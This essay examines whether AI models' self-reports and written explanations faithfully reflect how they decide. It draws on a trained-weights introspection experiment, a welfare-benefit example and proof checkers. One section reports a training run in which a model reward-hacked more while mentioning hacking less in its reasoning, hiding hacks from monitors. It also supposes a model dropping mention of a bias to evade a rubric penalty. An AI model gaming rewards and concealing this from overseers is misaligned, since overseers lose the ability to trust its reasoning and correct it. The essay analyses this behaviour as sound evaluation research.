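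Wang's argument is weaker when the reader wants a justification and does not care about the cause. The man with £3,400 has no right to the benefit, whatever led the officer or the model to refuse him, and he can learn this from a letter that correctly cites the capital limit. The letter becomes misleading only if someone uses it as evidence of how the office decides claims in general. Wang also sets no numerical threshold, and argues that the right measure depends on the target. This is sensible, but two reviewers could then apply the four requirements to the same study and disagree about whether it passes.

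### Asking a model for weights it was trained to use

The synthetic approach also works for written explanations. Researchers can train a model to decide in a known way and then ask it to describe how it decides.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats. Every option has five attributes, and each decision-maker has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The decision-maker picks the option with the higher total:

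total = Σ weightᵢ × valueᵢ

Suppose Macbeth weighs only two attributes, with weights of −40 for floor area and 70 for ceiling height. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a large flat with low ceilings (0.9 and 0.2) scores −36 + 14 = −22. A small flat with high ceilings (0.3 and 0.8) scores −12 + 56 = 44, so Macbeth chooses the small one. A model cannot find these weights by guessing what most people want, because most people don't dislike space.

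Plunkett and colleagues trained each model on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. The training data did not include the weights. The researchers then had each model make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it was using. They asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute in separate conversations, where it could not see its earlier choices and work out the weights from them.

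| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use and the random weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights in use and reports from the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights in use and the trained model's own reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that the models had learned the random weights well but not perfectly. Plunkett and colleagues therefore compared the reports with the weights the models actually used, so the result measures faithfulness.

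For the bottom row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The improvement also extended to 100 new decision-makers for whom the models had no special training and relied on their existing assumptions. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Those assumptions probably resemble common sense, so good guesses could account for part of these correlations, which makes the random weights the cleaner test.

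A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 means about 56%. Each estimate of the weights a model used rests on only 50 choices, so measurement error may have lowered these correlations. But correlation ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still score 1. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found for people's reports of their own weights is about 0.80.

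This experiment meets most of Wang's requirements. It has an exact target, the researchers created the cause themselves, and the untrained model serves as the storyteller and fails. The experiment shows that the kind of test Wang requires is possible, but it does not refute Wang's argument, which is about explaining people's decisions. Its scope is narrow, since every decision was a choice between two options with five attributes.

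Plunkett and colleagues also leave open the possibility that training on the choices gave the models a tendency to report the right weights as a side effect, without any ability to examine how they decide. A user who needs accurate reports only about similar choices could accept that, but it matters more to someone who wants to trust reports about a kind of decision that nobody has tested.

Later work has not settled the question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, calls the experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe their own workings, including which input words mattered to a decision. They did this more accurately than other models trained to describe them, but often could not do it without training. *Agentic Large Language Models* judges the overall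 evidence mixed. In one study it cites, models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

Self-reports are appealing because they are easy to obtain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that anyone can ask a model a follow-up question without special tools or access to its internals.

An evaluator could run the same experiment with the welfare benefit by training a model on decided claims, without stating the rules, and then asking it for the conditions. The benefit should have an unexpected rule, such as swapped limits for in-patients and out-patients, because a model could guess an ordinary age or capital limit from its earlier training on text about real benefits. The evaluator should also run the dedicated test sets before reading the reports, because a faithful report will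 leave out the distance condition if the model has not learned it.

### What happened when training acted on the reasoning

Developers can use rubrics to train models as well as to test them, and Akyürek and colleagues mention research that uses rubric scores as rewards. A model then gets a higher reward for an explanation that looks acceptable, and Google has published an example of how this can go wrong.

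Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training on this reasoning by analysing an existing small run that included such training. The analysis looked at reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. During the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

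These percentages measure different things, but they can be combined if the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of hacks that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. A developer who searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have seen a 61% fall and might have concluded that the model was hacking less.

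Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring process could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. This evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

The same thing could happen with a welfare rubric. Suppose a model wrongly counts age against claimants over 80, and a developer uses the rubric's 8-point deduction for irrelevant reasons as a training penalty. The model can avoid the penalty by deciding properly or by no longer mentioning age, and both work equally well because the deduction applies only to the text. Either way, the rubric scores would rise, and reviewers would lose the sentence that revealed the fault.

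A developer who wants to change how a model decides should therefore reward correct decisions on cases that isolate each condition, and keep explanations out of the reward so that they remain useful as evidence. In Google's run, the pressure was on reasoning written before the answer, whereas a rubric usually grades an explanation written for a reader. A developer may have good reasons to train that explanation for clarity, but an evaluator should then treat it as a justification and look elsewhere for evidence of how the model decided.

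Training on reports can be safer when the true reasons are known, as in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, because the reward depends on accuracy instead of appearance. Even there, the training rewarded models for reporting the random weights they were supposed to use, not the slightly different weights they were using. The researchers chose this so that the models could not improve merely by learning to report their common-sense deviations from the random weights.

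### Why mathematics can do without approved reasons

A mathematical proof is also a written argument that can take many correct forms. For example, there are at least two ways to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The first is to factorise the expression as n(n + 1), which is even because one of two consecutive numbers must be even. The second is to check that n² and n are both even when n is even and both odd when n is odd, so their sum is always even. A rubric based on the first proof might assign most of its points to the factorisation, and the second proof would then lose marks.

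A proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It accepts both proofs and would accept a third that nobody had thought of, so no expert needs to list the acceptable arguments. It also rejects arguments that only look rigorous. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found models using subtly illogical steps to make speculative answers to hard mathematics problems look proven, and a checker would reject the first such step.

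The welfare rules are precise enough to be written in formal language. If the six conditions and the facts of the claim were formalized, a checker would accept an explanation that derives the refusal from the man's 70 miles, and also one that derives it from his £3,400. It would reject the explanation that relies on missed contributions, because the record contains none. This would solve the problem of the omitted reason without anyone having to correct a rubric.

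The result is only as reliable as the formal version of the rules. If the formula wrongly refuses claimants with exactly £3,000, the checker will accept a proof that such a claimant must be refused. A valid proof also doesn't show how a model made its decision. This matters in a welfare office, where a model that refused one claimant for a bad reason may wrongly refuse the next, though it hardly matters for a theorem, which is true however someone found the proof.

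Most legal questions also involve steps that no checker can perform, such as deciding whether conduct was improper under Dutch tort law. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) shows how much can depend on such steps. Six people with legal training assessed whether descriptions of AI systems complied with articles of the European Union's AI Act, with three reading each description. Although they all worked from the same legal text and had attended the same training session, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.651, which *AIReg-Bench* calls too low for strong conclusions.

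Medical explanations are also hard to check because the facts rarely guarantee a diagnosis. A doctor can reason well from a patient's symptoms to the most probable diagnosis and still have to withdraw it when a test result arrives. In a proof, a conclusion that follows from the premises still follows when someone adds a fact. A checker for medical explanations would need probabilities for each step and a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to act, both approved by physicians.
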